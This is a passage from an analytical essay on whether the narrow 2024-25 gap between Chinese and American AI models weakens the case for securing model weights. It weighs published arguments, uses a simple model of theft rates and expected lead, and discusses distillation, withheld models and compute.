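| All of them stay on trend, and the lag does not grow | They needed little of this access, or they kept it |

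The comparison with ByteDance is valid only if ByteDance keeps its own supply of chips. Huawei's progress could also hide the effect of losing rented chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. The hardware gap is large. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running a model.

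The strongest evidence that the lag depended on access would be Chinese models trained after February 2027 falling below trend, with the largest falls at the companies that had lost the most access. If Chinese developers instead stayed on trend, the conclusion would depend heavily on whether the restrictions had held. If the developers had lost most of their rented chips and could no longer collect much from any American model, it would be hard to argue that they had needed either one to keep up.

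## Whether the record weakens the case for security

The restrictions of late 2026 will not show clearly in Chinese models until well into 2027. The record of 2024 and 2025 has meanwhile given critics of the security view an argument of their own:

1. In 2024 and 2025 the best Chinese models came within months of the best American ones.
2. Nobody stole the weights of an American model to bring this about.
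3. So a lead in AI can erode within months without theft.
4. So security does not mainly determine how long a lead lasts.

Few people defend all four steps. Several defend some of them, usually while arguing about something else.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest case that leads are short in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The paper is about safety regulation, which some American officials and companies want to reduce so that the United States can get ahead and stay there. Abiri calls the belief that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead the "durable lead assumption", and he thinks it is false because rivals catch up in months. Chinese companies did so even though, by the figures he cites, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. He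 thinks they caught up because costs fall quickly, developers publish a great deal, researchers change jobs, and export controls push Chinese companies to become more efficient.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University come closer to concluding that the case for security is weaker in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that the core techniques for building AI systems are well known and that rival states can match frontier models within months. They therefore think attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would gain a few months at most, and they would rather governments worked on making society harder to harm.

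Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once somebody has reached a level of capability, the cost of matching it falls fast, often from that of a world-class computing cluster to that of a good gaming chip within a couple of years. But she says explicitly that her argument does not apply to policies aimed at the frontier. A lead is measured at the frontier, so her reasoning explains why each American model loses its edge but not how far ahead the next one will be.

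### How well the premises hold

The gap did narrow, though less than some of Abiri's figures suggest. He cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the Chinese deficit on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. But R1 scored 97.3% on MATH in January 2025, so even a much better model could barely have outscored it. His figures also stop in February 2025, before the lag on Epoch AI's index doubled in the second half of that year.

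It is less certain whether anybody stole weights, because outsiders only know about the public cases. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Abiri mentions the leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, after which outsiders built a family of models on it. Chinese developers could download LLaMA too, but it was well behind GPT-4, and nothing suggests that a leaked American model brought V3 or R1 close to the frontier.

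Some people in the industry believe that much more has been stolen. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a policy brief that urges Washington to "go on offense", cites interviews in which employees of American developers reportedly said that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Neither Mahmood nor Andreessen offers evidence, and the record fits these beliefs poorly. If Chinese developers had been receiving American models before release, a lag of 4 to 14 months behind the public versions would be surprisingly long. Chinese intelligence could have stolen the files without sharing them with the developers, but then the theft would not explain the developers' progress.

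Even if nobody stole weights, theft may still have helped erode leads, because somebody may have stolen methods. Abiri's list of ways AI spreads includes the LLaMA leak and the 2023 breach at OpenAI, both of which better security might have prevented. His evidence shows that leads were short under the security of the time. He doesn't try to show that they would have been equally short under good security, and his argument against deregulation doesn't depend on it.

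Mahmood accepts that Chinese developers have followed American ones closely but attributes this to distillation. He argues that the lag has been so steady since early 2025 that a cycle of copying an American model's answers and releasing a Chinese model a few months later explains it better than independent work does. He adds that a US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation for both V3 and R1.

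The steadiness of the lag is weak evidence for this, because a constant disadvantage in compute would also produce a constant lag. The lag was also not very steady. Distillation probably helped, but DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 before the period that any dated accusation covers.

The claim that leads can erode without theft therefore holds in a weaker form. Chinese developers could probably have come within a year of the frontier without stealing anything, and quite possibly much closer.

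### Leaked secrets or independent work

Aschenbrenner predicted that Chinese developers would catch up quickly if American secrets leaked. The narrow gap therefore counts against his argument only to the extent that those developers arrived at their methods independently.

DeepSeek developed V3 mostly independently. R1 is a little less clear, because the launch of o1 probably showed DeepSeek which approach to pursue, but OpenAI revealed that information itself by releasing o1 as a product.

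Aschenbrenner could argue that a leak came first and the citations afterwards, and nobody can rule this out. But the more closely a leaked secret resembles published work, the less time it can have saved. A tip to try a published idea would have spared DeepSeek only some failed experiments, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on secrets that provide capabilities a lab would otherwise take years to reach.

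Aschenbrenner's best historical example shows when secrecy can delay a rival by years. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite incorrectly. German physicists had no published figure to check his result against, so their bomb project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

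Secrecy worked in the graphite case because the German team made a mistake and had no way to notice it. If they had seen a working graphite reactor, they would have checked Bothe's measurement. Chinese developers in late 2024 had that kind of evidence about o1, because they could use it and read its scores. The graphite case supports keeping results secret before there is a product, but it has little bearing on protecting the methods behind a model that anyone can buy.

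### How much security can add to a lead

The formula in the first section gave rivals' own progress a constant monthly chance of ending the lead. A variation, also only an illustration, gives them a fixed catch-up time instead. Suppose rivals would match the leader after *T* months without stealing anything. Until then, a theft that ends the lead at once may happen at any time, at a constant rate of *h* per month. The chance that no theft has happened by month *t* is e^(−*ht*), and adding this up from the start to month *T* gives

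expected lead = (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*.

With perfect security, *h* is zero and the lead lasts the full *T* months.

| Months rivals need without theft | Theft rate per month | Average wait for a theft, in months | Expected lead, in months | Months that perfect security adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.02 | 50 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 36 | 0.02 | 50 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
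| 36 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.7 | 26.3 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 34.0 |

At a theft rate of 0.1 per month, perfect security lengthens the lead from 5.0 months to 7 if rivals need 7 months to catch up without theft, and from 9.7 months to 36 if they need 36. The gain is about 13 times as large in the second case. When theft is rare, the gain is roughly *hT*²/2, where *h* is the theft rate and *T* is the time rivals need without theft, so halving that time cuts the value of security to about a quarter.

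Security still has value when the natural lead is short. If thefts come every two months on average, a lead that would last seven months without theft lasts an average of 1.9 months, so perfect security would more than triple it.

Aschenbrenner thought that rivals without American secrets would need years to catch up. If they need only months, most of the benefit he expected from security disappears. But the measured lag alone can't refute the case for security, because Epoch AI's average lead of seven months already reflects any thefts that took place. If hidden thefts happened every 50 months on average, an expected lead of seven months would mean that rivals needed about 7.5 months to catch up on their own. If thefts happened every ten months, rivals would have needed about 12 months. If they happened every seven months, the observed lead would be consistent with rivals who could never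 have caught up on their own.

No company can achieve perfect security. A security expert consulted by Aschenbrenner thought China could probably still steal the most valuable weights after a private company's crash programme, if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would reduce the chance to single digits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think the strictest protections for insights might need government help. If better security only cut the theft rate from 0.1 to 0.05, a seven-month natural lead would last 5.9 months instead of 5.0.

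Strict security also slows the leader down. Aschenbrenner uses a 10% slowdown as an example and thinks it well worth accepting, since he would rather the United States kept its lead while doing research at 90% of full speed than lost everything to theft. But his comparison assumes rivals would otherwise steal everything at once. With a theft rate of 0.1 and a natural lead of seven months, perfect security adds two months to the lead. A leader working at 90% speed loses two months of progress in 20 months, so the slowdown would cancel the gain in less than two years, unless the rivals depended so heavily on the leader that they slowed down too. With a natural lead of three years, canceling the gain would take more than two decades.

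### Following and overtaking

Defenders of security can fairly object that the American lead has narrowed but not disappeared. No Chinese model has ever ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Chinese models caught up with each leading American model within months, but by then an American company usually had a better one.

Abiri notes that following is easier than leading. A follower can take the lead only through its own inventions, so DeepSeek's rapid catch-up is weak evidence that it could have led.

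If Chinese developers stay behind because their methods only let them follow, the American position looks safer than the phrase "eroding lead" suggests. But this doesn't support the case for security in particular, because security isn't what keeps them behind. Theft wouldn't put them ahead either, since a developer that steals the leader's model can at most draw level.

Aschenbrenner answers that matching American methods could be enough for China to pull ahead, because it may be able to build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and so end up with more compute. The reasoning is sound, but the outcome would depend on construction as well as theft, and by 2026 the United States still had far more AI computing capacity.

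### When AI does the research

The record is least informative about the danger that worries Aschenbrenner most, the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Stealing GPT-4 in 2023 would have given a developer a chatbot that its own staff could match a year or so later, whereas stealing an automated researcher would give it a large workforce that could start improving the next model at once. Covino and Delaney make the same point about models that American companies build for their own use.

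Faster progress would also make a seven-month lag a larger gap in capability. At 15 ECI points a year, roughly the recent pace, a seven-month lag equals about 9 points. At five times that pace, it equals about 44, nearly twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Kapoor and Narayanan take a lead of a few months as a reason not to rely on restrictions. If progress were very fast, the same lead might give one country systems that the other can't defend against.

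However, the lag might not stay at seven months. If both sides sped up fivefold, the follower would cover the same nine points in about six weeks, and the gap would stay at nine points. If only the leader sped up that much, the gap would grow to 44 points after seven months. Which of these happens depends on whether the follower gets research tools as good as the leader's, and stealing the weights would be one way to get them.

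This is a strong reason to protect such models, and nothing in the record of 2024 and 2025 weakens it. The record does show that Chinese developers are good at building what they know to be possible, so they might have an automated researcher some months after the leader. They could still be close behind if the leader's research sped up gradually, but even a short delay would matter a great deal if it sped up within a few weeks.

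The timing is uncertain too. In April 2026 Epoch AI described AI's effect on the speed of research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Companies can't wait until then to start work on security. War on the Rocks notes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve from month to month. A company might therefore be right to start protecting its weights while a thief would still gain little from them.

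### If companies stop releasing their best models

Chinese developers caught up while American companies were selling nearly everything good they built, which gave rivals outputs to distil and working products to imitate.

Public access to the best models may be ending. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the gap between internal and public models could widen and that some important systems may never be released. The America First Policy Institute, which published Mahmood's brief, says the best models are already unknown to the public. Governments can also limit access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

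Withholding models would make security more valuable, because rivals would need longer to catch up without theft. If withholding doubled that time from 7 months to 14, and the theft rate were 0.1 per month, the expected lead would rise only from 5.0 months to 7.5, because there would be more time for a theft to happen. Perfect security would then add 6.5 months instead of 2.0. A company that withholds its best models but secures them poorly gives up sales and gains little of the extra lead.

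The lag of 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to a world in which the best models stay inside the companies, though it still has some relevance. A company that hides a model from customers usually tells investors or governments something about it, and thousands of employees may know more. Selling models also pays for the next round of chips, so no company can withhold all its models for long unless a government or a very patient investor covers the cost. A delay of months seems more likely than permanent secrecy, at least while several American companies compete.

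### Compute as the rival explanation

If security doesn't mainly determine how long leads last, compute is the obvious alternative. Epoch AI calls it the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed fairly constant because the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much.

In Abiri's figures, the United States had ten times as much compute but a lead of only a few months. That is about what one should expect, though it seems to point the other way. By the lag formula in the section on training costs, with sixfold algorithmic progress, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about nine months. Abiri is right that such a lead is short, but it can last as long as the tenfold advantage does.

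The same formula gives a rough ceiling on what American secrets were worth. An average lag of seven months corresponds to a total advantage of about sixfold in effective compute, which combines chips, methods and data. The advantage is between fourfold and ninefold if algorithmic progress is threefold to tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner thought that well-kept secrets alone could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. If secrets had added a factor of ten to a tenfold advantage in chips, the lag would have been about 17 months.

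The American advantage was much smaller than that. Either the secrets leaked, as he feared, or rivals found substitutes, or the secrets were never worth that much. If DeepSeek had a third to a half of its rivals' compute, as Amodei guessed, only a factor of two or three is left for everything else. DeepSeek's founder conceded a similar gap when he said that Chinese laboratories were about four times less efficient than the best foreign ones. These estimates are imprecise, but they all point to a modest American advantage in methods.

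Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about fivefold a year, compared with the threefold gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 60% of the combined growth. Many of the methods were public, so secrets must account for much less than the remaining 40%.

An advantage in compute also lasts longer than an equal advantage in secrets. A method that halves the compute a developer needs helps as much as doubling its chips, but only until a rival finds something equally good, which may take months. The rival can match the chips only by buying, renting or building more of them. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations combined own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, mainly because of chip controls and the difficulty of expanding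 Chinese chip production.

A stolen method is also of little use without chips to train with, whereas stolen weights already contain the results of the victim's training compute. Covino and Delaney describe how a Chinese company could steal an unreleased American model and transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones, bypassing both the chip controls and years of American investment. The thief would still need chips to run what it stole, and an automated researcher would be less useful to a company that could run only a tenth as many copies as the victim.

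Compute and security therefore only partly substitute for each other. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that compute explains more of the American lead than security does, and protecting weights matters partly because theft could cancel the advantage compute provides.

### What is left of each version of the claim

The record comes closest to refuting the view that the security of model weights determines how long a lead lasts, at least for 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba came close to the frontier with models whose structure and development outsiders can largely follow, and there is no sign that they had American weights. The view is untested for future models that can do research. It is more plausible for those models, because stealing one would give a rival much more than stealing GPT-4 would have, and the leader may no longer be selling access to anything comparable that rivals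 could learn from.

Aschenbrenner's claim about secret methods is weaker than it was in June 2024. Within a year Chinese developers were using both reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the methods he had hoped to keep from them. Published work and their own experiments explain most of how they did it. The record suggests that a secret method typically gave its owner a lead of months once a product based on it was on sale, and perhaps more before then. It doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because undetected leaks could have saved Chinese developers some time.

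The record does least to weaken the claim that a lead depends on controlling all access, which Anthropic comes closest to making. Chinese developers did use American chips, and by 2026 there was good evidence that several of them were distilling American models on a large scale. But much of the claim's strength comes from including chips, so it is largely a claim about compute. There is less evidence that access to model outputs mattered when the gap first closed, because most of the documented copying came later. If Chinese models fall below their earlier trend in 2027 after their developers lose access to both chips and outputs, the claim will look much stronger, even if nobody can say how much of the fall was due to each.
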